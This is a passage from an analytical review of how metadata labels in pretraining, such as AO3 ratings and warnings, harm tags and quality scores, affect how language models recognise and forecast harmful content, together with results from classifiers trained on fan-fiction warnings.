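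A further result suggests that some of the gain depends little on the label's content. Putting the same five new, meaningless tokens in front of most sequences raised the average to 47.1%, achieving more than half of the gain from fine topics. The model learned to pay more or less attention to these tokens depending on the document's quality. It had apparently used them to keep track of something it inferred for itself.

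Prabhumoye and colleagues had found that exact toxicity scores steered a model much less well than two fixed numbers did. Their finding is compatible with this one, which concerns general knowledge rather than how reliably a particular label controls the output.

### More labels and lower loss

An AO3 header combines a rating, warnings and tags. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that combining labels helped no more than using one. A model trained with both the address and the fine-grained quality score in front of each document learned faster at first but finished about level with ordinary pretraining. Putting the address in front and the coarse quality score at the end did no better than the address alone.

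They also split addresses into parts. The opening "https://" received much of the model's attention but did not improve its scores. The model scored 47.2% with only the domain name and 46.9% with only the rest of the address, both below its score with the full address. The last part of an address often summarises the page, as "Metadata" does in the address of Wikipedia's article on metadata. When this part was placed before the document, training loss fell nearly as fast as with the full address, because the model could copy words from it into its predictions.

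Author tags and story summaries could have the same effect. If a header contains "vampires" and "blood drinking", the model can predict those words in the story more easily without learning anything about how vampire stories develop. A drop in training loss would therefore be poor evidence that AO3 headers teach a model to recognise or anticipate violence.

### What the models represented

Test scores for science and common sense may not capture what a model learns from a label, so Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also trained probes on each of the models' 16 layers. Each probe was a small neural network trained to identify a page's topic, its quality, or which of 13 authors had written a newspaper article. Its input was the activations at the document's 100th token, or at the last token if the document was shorter.

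In a middle layer, the ordinary model did worst on all three tasks. Addresses and fine topics helped most with authorship, and addresses and fine quality scores helped most with quality. The models that did best on topic had either fine quality scores before the document or addresses or fine topics after it. Neither the position nor the kind of label easily explains this result.

The comparison between coarse and fine labels placed before the text is more important for ratings. With either kind of label, a probe could identify topics in the model's layers more easily than after ordinary pretraining, and fine labels did slightly but consistently better than coarse ones across the layers. The researchers left the label empty for this test, so the probe could not pick it up from the prompt. Coarse labels therefore improved the model's representation of unlabelled text, although they did not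 raise its test scores.

This is some evidence that labels teach recognition even when they come first and the model never has to predict them. Higuchi and colleagues found the opposite with short openings of artificial text, but the topic may be much clearer from 100 tokens of an educational page.

When the labels came at the end of documents, the researchers could test directly whether a model recognized quality by asking it to score new texts. The model trained with fine quality scores did this very accurately. But its representations of topic were worse than those of the model trained with coarse scores, especially in the early layers. The researchers suspect that predicting the exact number took up too much of the model's capacity.

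The probes support this explanation better than the test scores do. In the table above, the model with coarse scores at the end averaged about 0.4 points higher than the one with fine scores, but the whole difference comes from Social IQA, a test of social situations, where the coarse-score model got 40.6% and the fine-score model got 36.5%. Both averaged about 48.0% on the other eight tests.

### Readable labels in a large model

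Most of these models are tiny by current standards, but at least one developer, the Chinese AI company StepFun, has used labels in a much larger one. Its model, described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), has 196 billion parameters, uses 11 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on more than 17 trillion tokens. StepFun put a readable line before each training example, listing the example's content type, language, domain and source.

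For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun trained the model to predict this line as well as the text. After that, it kept the line in front of the text but stopped training the model to predict it. StepFun hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the labels as cues, so training could concentrate on the text. Its account of the labels includes no comparison with a model trained without them. *Step 3.5 Flash* is therefore evidence that readable labels are practical at a large scale, but not that they improve the model.

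### The reversal curse

A model that has learned p(text | label) could use Bayes' rule to label a text, but language models do not necessarily make this kind of inference on their own, and in one well-known case they fail to.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, always with the description before the name. The model then produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts trained with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% when the model was given the name and 0.0% when it was given the description. In the latter case, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

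Larger models, more paraphrases and extra facts shown in both orders did not help. Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know what GPT-4 had trained on.

A label in front of a story is a fairly direct parallel, because training teaches the model to predict text from a label, while recognition requires it to infer the label from the text. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the failure occurs because training on "A is B" reinforces predicting B from A but does not directly reinforce predicting A from B. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) claims more generally that models trained to predict tokens in one order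 struggle to retrieve the same information in another.

The failure applies to facts that a model learned during training. Berglund and colleagues found that a model can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. Someone can also still apply Bayes' rule outside the model, because the calculation only needs the model's probability for the text given each label. For facts learned with the name first, they could put each name in front of a description and see which one makes the description most probable. Krause and colleagues' toxicity detector worked in much the same way.

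### Later work on the curse

Models can identify the right name much more often when they choose from a list of options. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned several chat models on similar facts. After training on text that put the name before the description, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 2.7% when it had to supply the name for a description. It scored 78.3% when it could choose from four names, where guessing would score 25%.

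The multiple-choice result is relevant because someone who asks a model for an AO3 warning can list the six options, but it depended on the order of the training text. After training with the description first, the same model scored 86.1% when supplying the name and only 31.4% when choosing one. Lin and colleagues suggest that models recall facts by starting from the names in a question, so they do badly if their training never went from name to description. A label in front of a story is somewhat like a name in front of a description, which would favour multiple choice. The comparison is loose, however, because a warning applies to thousands of stories while a name belongs to one person.

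*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports the closest parallel to masked labels. It tests two training methods that hide words in a sentence and make the model predict them. (This kind of masking is almost the opposite of loss masking.) Models trained this way could often reverse facts they had seen in only one order. On one set of invented celebrities, the two methods scored 86.4% and 45.0%. Both scores fell to zero when the models never had to fill in the first item of a fact, and the same happened on two other sets of facts.

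The model also never has to predict a loss-masked label. If the result carries over, a model trained only on masked labels in front of text would be poor at naming them, even if it responded well to them as cues. Even when the methods worked, Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign that the model had formed one representation of the fact for both directions. It seemed to have stored the reverse separately.

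It may be enough for the model to predict the label in some other context. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about Alice's husband, but they raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions from nearly 0% to 50%. The model never saw the facts in reverse, but it did have to predict the names, which is consistent with the weaker lesson from Coda-Forno and colleagues that an item has to be a prediction target somewhere.

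More text alone is unlikely to solve the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that it persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare, so many never appear in both orders. They train on each text a second time with its words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This would move a label from the start of a story to the end, where the model would have to predict it from the story. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) traces the failure to inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts, and describes these problems as far from solved.

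The reversal curse is probably milder for human-written labels. The facts in these experiments are arbitrary pairs that a model can only memorise, whereas violent stories share many features. Labels made of ordinary words also appear both before and after the text they describe. For example, a review may describe a murder and then call the book violent, which trains the model to go from text to label. The model gets no such training for a special token that a developer adds and masks. The curse should therefore be most severe for artificial control tokens and least severe for phrases like "graphic violence", though nobody seems to have tested this.

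### What this suggests for ratings

AO3's five ratings, including "Not Rated", come before the text and resemble the coarse quality scores in the experiments of Fan, Hashemi and colleagues. Coarse scores placed before the text did not improve test results, so ratings would probably not make a model better in general. Authors' free-form tags are closer to the fine-grained topic labels, which did improve them. This reasoning extends findings about machine-assigned labels to human ones, and authors apply tags far less consistently than a single language model does.

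The test results are weak evidence about harm because the models trained on educational pages and answered questions about science, everyday knowledge and language. A rating could teach a model a lot about explicit stories without changing its score on these questions. The probes are better evidence, and they suggest that even a coarse label before a document can improve how a model represents the property the label describes. If this is true of ratings, a model might represent how explicit a story is and still rate it badly when asked.

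Moving the rating to the end would address that weakness, since the model would have to work out the rating from the story. The coarse quality score also did slightly better at the end than in front. But a rating at the end could not help the model predict the story, and training would give the model no direct practice at writing a story to match a given rating. A developer who wanted both benefits could choose one end at random for each story, so that the model sometimes reads the rating as a cue and sometimes has to supply it. Putting the rating at both ends would not work, because the model would copy the second from the first.

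## Whether a model can forecast harm from the opening of a text

Most experiments so far have tested the model after it has already read the harmful words. Fewer have tested whether it can forecast harm, which a label in front of the text might help or hinder. One experiment with artificial grammars found that labels can weaken forecasting. Another, with a harm tag scattered through web pages, seems at first to show that labels improve it.

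### Thirty-two grammars

Higuchi and colleagues generated their own text so that they knew exactly what each label revealed. A program began with a single symbol, replaced it with two or three others, and then did the same to each of those, for five rounds. The resulting texts were 32 to 243 tokens long. In each round, the program applied one of two sets of replacement rules, chosen at random, to the whole text. The five choices give 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, and the list of choices served as the text's label.

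The researchers trained small models with none, one, three or all five of the labels in front of the text. They replaced the labels with blank tokens in half of the training texts, so every model also trained without them. They excluded the labels from the loss.

Linear probes were trained to predict a text's grammar from a model's activations, averaged over five tokens at a time. A prediction counted as correct only if it got every choice up to a given round right, so random guessing would get all five choices right 1 time in 32. After five tokens of unlabelled text, probes on the models trained with three or five labels did about as well as chance, while probes on the model trained without labels did notably better. The gap had largely closed after 50 or 100 tokens.

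In a second test, each model continued an unlabelled opening, and a program checked whether the finished text was grammatical. The table gives the share that passed:

| Labels in training | 5-token opening | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| One | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| Five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

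The sharp drop at five tokens was gone by ten tokens, where the model trained with three labels already outperformed the one trained with none. Training with a single label did not clearly hurt performance at any of these lengths.

The completion scores measure forecasting less directly than the probes do. A text passed if it obeyed the pooled rules of all 32 grammars, so a model could mistake one grammar for another and still pass. The average loss on unlabelled text was nearly the same for every model, even near the start. At token position 5, it was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the one trained with five labels. This is hard to reconcile with the second model being unable to identify the grammar at all.

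### Why a label might weaken a forecast

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with the predictive distribution, the model's probabilities for the rest of a text given its opening. A model that doesn't know the grammar has to average over all the possible ones, just as it would over unknown labels, and weight each by p(grammar | opening). For a model trained with labels, that weight splits further:

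p(grammar | opening) = the sum, over all labels, of p(label | opening) × p(grammar | opening, label)

When the label is present in training, the model learns only the second part of this sum, the easier task of narrowing down the grammar with the label's help. It learns to forecast the label from the opening, p(label | opening), only on the unlabelled half of the texts. It therefore forecasts badly when given a short opening and no label, and this error affects everything else it predicts. A longer opening makes the label obvious, so the model can use what it learned with the label's help. This would explain why the models trained with one or three labels eventually overtook the one trained with none.

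This explains the effect of length quite well, but the unchanged loss less well. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the better-practised part of the sum makes up for the worse one. The two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every position in the text, including the early ones where the forecast had collapsed. The theory also does not explain why practice on half of the texts was not enough.

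### From grammars to warnings

A header could make forecasting unnecessary for a model in the same way, but several differences suggest the effect would be much smaller with real warnings.

Half of the artificial texts had labels, but labelled stories are a tiny part of the web, so a model trained on the web learns from nearly all unlabelled text. Real warnings also convey less information. Each choice of rules in the experiment conveys one bit, while AO3's violence warning, which about 7.3% of works carry, conveys 0.38 bits per work on average. The five-way rating conveys at most 2.3 bits, which is between the amounts conveyed by the single label that did no harm and the three labels that did. A header with many free-form tags could convey much more.

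The largest difference between the artificial text and human-written text is how much evidence the opening contains about what follows. Five tokens of artificial text contained evidence about the grammar, since the model trained without labels could use it. The first page of a novel may contain no evidence of a death in the last chapter, in which case no kind of training would help a model forecast the death from that page.

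Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that labels placed in front of real web pages improved what their probes could detect after 100 tokens. The grammar experiment is therefore only a weak reason to expect AO3's headers to make forecasting worse, though it is still a good reason to doubt that a header automatically teaches forecasting.

### A tag that the model has to predict

A developer can avoid the problem by training the model to predict the label within the text. *Safety Pretraining* used a single harm tag, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, first scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Two classifiers then scored the rest, and each page received the higher of their two scores. A program inserted the tag only in texts flagged as unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of each text's length. As Sam, Goyal and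 colleagues explain in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), training treats the tag as ordinary text, so the model learns to predict it like any other token.

This gives the tag's probability a useful meaning. Roughly one token in twenty of a flagged text is a tag, so for an ideal predictor

p(tag comes next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(text is flagged | text so far)

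Dividing the tag's probability by 0.05 gives an estimate, at any point from the first word onward, of how likely the whole text is to be of the harmful kind. Near the start of a text, this estimate is a forecast because most of the text is still to come.

However, the tags' random positions limit how much forecasting this teaches. Safe text never contains the tag, so once one appears, the model can predict later tags without using the content. The first tag appears after about 20 tokens on average, and the chance that a flagged text goes 100 tokens without one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Flagged texts therefore train forecasting mainly over their first few dozen tokens, far too few for a story to develop slowly.

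The same arithmetic could cause a model to underestimate the risk of harm in a long text that nobody has tagged, such as a user's message. An ideal predictor would treat the missing tags as evidence that the text is safe. If the words of a 100-token message alone implied a 50% chance that it was harmful, the missing tags would lower that chance to about 0.6%. *Safety Pretraining* doesn't measure whether the trained model behaves this way.

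The researchers' method of generating text avoids this difficulty. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate continuations, extends each by one token at a time, and retains the most probable. After extending the candidates, Safe Beam Search also looks up the probability that the tag would come next in each, and discards the half for which the tag is most likely. It then keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates. All the candidates at a given step have the same length, so the missing tags favour each equally and do not change their order.

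Because Safe Beam Search only ranks candidates, it discards half of them even when all are harmless and keeps some even when all are dangerous. A candidate may also rank badly because it already contains something harmful, in which case the model has detected harm from a few words earlier rather than forecast it.

### What the tag achieved

The researchers measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. Most of the comparisons come after benign fine-tuning, a round of further training on harmless school mathematics, because such training tends to undo a model's safety training. All the models had 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the effect of the training data alone, with each row after the second adding to the one above:

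| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text that a language model rewrote with explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational pages on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Restricting the data to the safest text made the model less safe. The researchers think this happened because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' 4chan experiments and supports the view that models learn about harm from the text itself. The later rows add discussion of harm rather than labels, although a language model wrote that discussion.

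When the researchers used the harm tag in both pretraining and fine-tuning, attack success was about 8%, presumably with Safe Beam Search. When they introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, attack success was about 30%. They conclude that the tag has to be there from the start.

This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of timing. "Standard pretraining" suggests that the second model also missed the rewritten text, the refusals and the educational pages. If so, its 30% should be compared with the 38.8% for unfiltered text, and the 8% with the 20.0% in the last row. On that basis, the late tag lowered attack success by about 9 points and the early tag by about 12. The early tag still did much better in relative terms, removing more than half of the remaining successful attacks, while the late tag removed less than a quarter. The model that had the tag in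 pretraining also received some tagged examples in fine-tuning, so even this comparison isn't purely between early and late tagging.

Attack success is weak evidence of forecasting accuracy, because a model can refuse more often without getting better at telling which texts will turn harmful. *Safety Pretraining* reports no direct test of the tag as a detector, in its main text or its appendices. The detection scores in the appendices are for the outside classifiers that decided which texts to tag, and they show that these machine-assigned labels are noisy. Together, the classifiers caught 95% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, but they gave a lower score to a quarter of those it had scored 3 or higher.

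### Closer tests of a tag

Sam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, came closer to measuring what models learn from the tag. They trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens and introduced the interventions at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. They then trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web pages. The probes did best on models that had the tag from the start. Without the tag, introducing the other interventions early helped only slightly.

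This is some of the best evidence that a label inside the text improves a model's representation of harm, but it concerns recognition rather than forecasting, since the probes worked on texts the model had been given. It is also unclear whether the models without tags were trained on the same harmful passages. If they weren't, exposure to harmful text could explain part of the gain.

Safe Beam Search also generally worked best when models saw tags from the start of training. The exception was against adversarial strings that the researchers had optimised to break each model, where introducing tags after 20% or 60% of training worked better. Models that started earlier also saw more tags, so timing and quantity changed together, although Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of intervention data.

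In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models to produce a "red flag" token in harmful replies. They counted an attack as defeated if the model refused or if the token's probability passed a threshold. In the conversations they examined, the probability stayed low during harmless exchanges and rose sharply when harmful content appeared.

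Their training objective is closer to forecasting than random insertion is. It rewards the model for predicting the flag at every position up to the flag itself, including positions before anything harmful appears in the reply. As a side effect, the model learned to judge the request instead of the reply, so it also raised the flag in refusals. For two of the three models, the researchers therefore applied the objective only from a little way into the reply. They added the flag in fine-tuning, so their work tests whether a tag can serve as an alarm, but not what a model learns from tags in pretraining.

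### Forecasting a model's own reply

Developers of chatbots have a practical reason to forecast harm, because a reply appears on the user's screen while the model is still writing it. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, draw a distinction that is useful for stories too. A boundary detector looks for the first point at which a text has already become unsafe. A forecaster estimates how harmful the likely continuations are:

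risk(opening) = the average, over likely continuations, of harm(opening + continuation)

To train a forecaster, researchers had four language models continue each opening four times, scored the 16 continuations with a safety classifier, and used the average score as the target. They argue against the simpler method of giving every opening the label of its finished text, because that would mark words like "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever a harmful reply starts with them.

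An AO3 header is this kind of copied label, since the same warning applies to the first sentence and the last. The objection is less serious if there is enough data. Many harmless stories also begin with "The", and a model that minimises its loss over all of them will learn that the word barely predicts harm. Copied labels are noisy because each story provides only one ending, whereas Kavumba and colleagues had 16 for each opening, but the noise averages out over many stories.

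The forecaster StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of harmful replies by the end of the first unsafe sentence, compared with 89.9% for a boundary detector of the same size. In 91% of the test replies, the first unsafe sentence was the first sentence of the reply, so the test required little foresight. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that another monitor caught about half of harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. These figures don't separate forecasting from recognition either, because a monitor can recognise harm early if the reply is harmful from the start.

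In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a chat model's activations just after the first token of its reply, to predict whether three judge models would all classify the finished reply as harmful. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful replies that the classifier catches. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, F1 ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 on five sets of prompts. When they trained the classifier on one set and tested it on the other four, the average F1 fell to between 0.42 and 0.59.

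The scores for a second model, Qwen3, reached 0.83, but that figure deserves little weight because the published accuracy and F1 are consistent with a test set of 94 replies, only one of which was harmful. On such a set, a classifier that called every reply harmless would also have reached the published accuracy of 98.9%.

*AERIC* (2026) describes a similar monitor that predicts from activations whether harmful text is about to begin. Both systems read the activations of the model that is writing the text, so those activations may already reflect whether it is going to refuse. That information isn't available when a model reads someone else's story. Wang and colleagues found that the forecast was less accurate before the first token than after it, which fits this explanation because a refusal often shows in the first word.

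### Arguments that turn into insults

Conversations between people are a better test, because the forecaster has to predict what another person will write, and they also come with human labels. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Half of the discussions ended with a comment that a moderator removed for being rude or hostile. Each of these had a calm counterpart of similar length under the same original post. The models read every comment except the last, one at a time, and could raise an alarm after any of them.

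| Model | Accuracy | Attacks forecast | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (2019) | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 comments |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 comments |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 comments |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 comments |

The best model is 71% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so it has some ability to forecast, typically about four comments ahead. But it raises a false alarm in a third of calm discussions. All 13 models are small by the standards of late 2026, so 71% is not an upper limit.

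False alarms matter even more when harm is rare. Suppose a forecaster of AO3's violence warning caught 76.1% of the works that carry it and raised false alarms for 34.2% of the others. At a base rate of 7.3%, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

Much of the models' success may come from detecting that people are already annoyed. Tran and colleagues built versions of the best models that couldn't use the earlier conversation, and their accuracy was within 2.5% of the full versions'. The models were also poor at identifying when an argument had calmed down. Gemma 2 raised an alarm and later rightly withdrew it in 8.4% of discussions, but it wrongly withdrew a correct alarm in 6.6%.

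Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, trace this to how the models are trained. Moderators' removals label only the conversation as a whole, so researchers give the models everything before the last comment and train them to predict whether that comment is an attack. Earlier work found that this gives better results than training on partial conversations. But it teaches a model to detect tension just before an outburst, which is different from forecasting it.

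Kim and colleagues also had nine volunteers play the same game on 84 discussions. By the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of calm discussions, compared with the model's 36.2%, but missed more attacks. The exact 15.6% figure is uncertain because it represents about seven discussions.

On average, the volunteers raised the alarm at a lower level of tension, as estimated by the model, than the model did, so they weren't simply more cautious about raising it. They seem to have been better at judging which tense moments would pass. The model's estimate of the tension fell after the next comment in 61% of the cases where the model raised an alarm, compared with 24% of the cases where the volunteers did.

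To imitate this, Kim and colleagues had a language model write ten possible replies at each tense moment, and they held back the alarm if more than seven were calm. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% while accuracy stayed at 70.9%, although the system also caught fewer attacks. Raising the alarm threshold, which requires no generated replies, achieved most of this improvement. At the same false alarm rate, its accuracy was 70.0%, about one percentage point lower.

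Two other papers base their predictions on generated text. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) predicts a conversation's outcome from future turns written by a model. It reports strong results, though the model often wrote a turn for the wrong speaker. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) uses a language model to summarise how a discussion on GitHub, a site for software projects, is developing, then predicts from the summary whether the discussion will turn toxic.

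### What carries over to stories

The opening of a novel may contain hints of later harm, because the novelist often knows the ending while writing the first page. People arguing online rarely plan an insult several comments ahead, so their early comments are less likely to contain such hints. Genre also helps, since a story that opens like a murder mystery will probably contain a murder. But a novelist may hide the ending on purpose, and the ending may be a hundred thousand words away.

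The training problem looks much the same in both, since each label covers the whole text. A model trained on complete stories with the warning at the end can rely on the violent scene and ignore the build-up. Training it to forecast would require cutting each story off before the harm begins, and AO3's labels don't mark that point. Some classifiers do a rough version of this by accident, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and so may have to label a long work from its opening alone.

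## How well classifiers trained on authors' warnings perform

Researchers have trained classifiers directly on AO3 stories and their authors' warnings. This is a much easier way to learn the warnings than pretraining, in which a language model has to learn them alongside everything else on the web. If a classifier trained only for this task can't predict which stories carry a warning, the connection between warning and text is probably weak, and a language model is unlikely to learn much from it.

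This argument is more reliable when a classifier succeeds, because success shows that the text contains evidence of the warning. A classifier may fail simply because it was too small or was given too little of the story. Most of the classifiers below use methods from 2020 or earlier, so a current language model might detect evidence that they missed.

### What counts as a good score

Most of these studies report F1. It combines precision, the share of the classifier's warnings that the author also gave, with recall, the share of the author's warnings that the classifier found:

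F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same F1 can be good or bad depending on how common the warning is. A program that puts the warning on every story has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of stories whose authors gave the warning, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.67 for a warning on half of the stories and 0.10 for a warning on one in twenty. A classifier with an F1 of 0.6 does worse than this program in the first case and far better in the second.

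When a classifier predicts several kinds of warning, micro-F1 is calculated from all its decisions together, so common warnings dominate the score. Macro-F1 is the average of each warning's F1 score, so rare warnings count as much as common ones.

### Violence

Wolska and colleagues made the first attempt in 2022, using AO3's violence warning. From the 571,525 works that carried it, they chose clear cases, where at least half of a work's other tags also appeared on other works with the warning. For a larger sample, they lowered this threshold to 40%. For comparison, they took works marked "No Archive Warnings Apply", preferring those whose tags never appeared on violent works. This selection left out many borderline stories, so the task was easier than it would be on the whole archive.

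The researchers trained two classifiers. One was a support vector machine (SVM), an older method, which they trained on a "bag of words" for each story, a record of which words and word pairs it contains but not where they appear. The other was BERT, which takes context into account but accepts at most 512 tokens.

| Sample | Share of violent works | F1 if every work gets the warning | SVM | BERT |
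|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, easier | 40% | 0.57 | 0.798 | 0.737 |
| Small, harder | 20% | 0.33 | 0.676 | 0.585 |
| Large, easier | 40% | 0.57 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| Large, harder | 20% | 0.33 | 0.686 | 0.635 |

The preprint's text swaps the two class ratios, but the counts in its table match the shares above. Both classifiers learned something, and the SVM had the higher F1 in all four samples.

Wolska and colleagues replaced these samples and results in the version published in 2023. They drew works at random instead of choosing them by how much their tags overlapped. Each new sample had 10,000 violent and 10,000 non-violent works from the whole archive, from popular works or from works with at least ten tags. Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. They also added Longformer, a neural model that accepts up to 4,096 tokens.

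| Sample | SVM | Longformer | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.3% | 85.9% | 77.5% |
| Popular | 89.2% | 85.6% | 79.9% |
| Ten or more tags | 86.6% | 84.4% | 75.6% |

F1 ranged from 0.786 to 0.893. (The paper's discussion gives a different range, 0.837 to 0.939, which does not match its table of results.)

The SVM predicted authors' violence warnings fairly well from the words in the text. "Blood" was by far the strongest sign of violence, followed by words like "dead", "kill" and "screams", while "kiss", "teasing" and "weekend" were signs of its absence. Wolska and colleagues had suspected that the SVM was recognising violent fictional worlds rather than violence, since the share of violent works ranges from about 5% to 30% across the 100 most common worlds. But in the random sample, the highest-ranked word tied to a particular world was "hannibal", in 84th place. This result gives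 some support to each of the first two views. The warning matches the content of the story, so a model could learn from it, but a model that has already learned what "blood" and "screams" mean may gain little from the warning.

Length is another clue to whether a work is violent. In the random sample, the median violent work had 6,773 words and the median non-violent work 1,869. If lengths are roughly log-normal, a classifier using only length could label between 65% and 71% of the sample correctly. A longer story is also more likely to contain the word "blood". The SVM did best on popular works, where the gap in length was widest, so some of its accuracy may come from length rather than violence.

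Ratings also strongly predicted the violence warning. In the random sample, about 78% of works rated "Mature" carried it, compared with about 11% of those for general audiences. A language model that reads an AO3 header can therefore make a good guess at the warning from the rating alone.

On the whole archive, classifiers with the same accuracy would produce many false alarms. AO3 had about 4.4 million works in the non-violent class, nearly eight for each violent one. At that ratio, about 44% of the SVM's warnings and about 28% of BERT's would be correct.

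### Thirty-six kinds of warning

AO3's fixed warnings omit most of what authors warn about, so Wiegmann and colleagues used the Additional Tags. They compiled 36 warning categories from the guidelines of eight universities. Twenty-nine are specific, such as suicide or kidnapping, and the other seven cover anything else in a broad group, such as aggression or mental health.

They then had to decide which of 9.7 million distinct tags belonged in which category. Two annotators classified by hand the 2,000 most common tags, which made up 52% of all tag uses. For the rest, the researchers used the links that AO3's volunteer tag wranglers had made between tags. They identified about 5,000 general tags at the top of this network and picked out by hand those that amounted to warnings. They then gave each warning tag's category to its synonyms and to the narrower tags below it. Where a narrower tag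 did not fit that category, they cut the link and gave the tag its own category.

This is a form of distant supervision, which means training a classifier on labels that people made for another purpose. The method categorized 41 million of the 53 million tag uses, although most of the tags turned out not to be warnings. Wiegmann and colleagues compared the automatic step with their own annotations and found that it had classified 94% of the 2,000 most common tags correctly, and 96% of a sample of about 1,000 rarer ones. Those figures are good but less impressive than they look, because always answering "not a warning" would have been right for about 69% of the first group and 85% of the second.

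The resulting labels reflect authors' warnings only indirectly, because annotation rules determine how tags are categorized. The rules count a tag for guillotines as death but ignore a tag for weapons, and they treat an alien pregnancy like any other pregnancy. The method also missed many explicit warnings, which some authors mark with "tw:" or "cw:", for "trigger warning" or "content warning". Wiegmann and colleagues counted 62,316 uses of tags with such markers, and the method found a category for only 56% of them, mainly because wranglers had never linked the rest to other tags.

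The share of works that carry a warning is not entirely clear. The paper's introduction gives it as about half, but its table of corpus counts lists 2.8 million works with a specific warning, 281,000 with a general one and 4.7 million with none, which would make it about 40%.

The researchers kept 1,092,322 English works for their experiments, all with at least one warning. A classifier trained on this set can learn which warnings a story needs, but it is given no examples of stories that need none. The scores therefore do not measure how often it would wrongly flag harmless fiction.

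### Scores for the 36 warnings

Wiegmann and colleagues tested an SVM, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), RoBERTa (a BERT-like model), and Longformer. The SVM and XGBoost used word counts from the whole story.

| Classifier | Text it uses | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Whole work | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| SVM | Whole work | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa | Up to 512 tokens | 0.45 | 0.23 |
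| Longformer | Up to 4,096 tokens | 0.36 | 0.21 |

These micro-F1 scores are less impressive than they look because one category is so common. "Pornography", which covers almost any tag for a sexual act without intent to harm, applies to 56% of the works. A program that gave every work this label would have a micro-F1 of about 0.38, slightly higher than Longformer's. Longformer scored about 0.1 higher than RoBERTa on the validation data, so its poor test result may be due more to how it was trained than to the amount of text it was given.

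XGBoost found only 40% of the warnings that authors had given, though 72% of the warnings it gave were correct. For a reader who depends on warnings, the missing 60% matter more than a few unnecessary ones.

The scores for single warnings are more informative. The third column shows what a program would score by giving the warning to every work:

| Warning | Share of works | F1 if every work gets it | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
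|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 56% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Violence | 14% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Death | 14% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Blood and gore | 7% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Suicide | 5% | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Childbirth | 4% | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Racism | 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Body-shaming | 0.02% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

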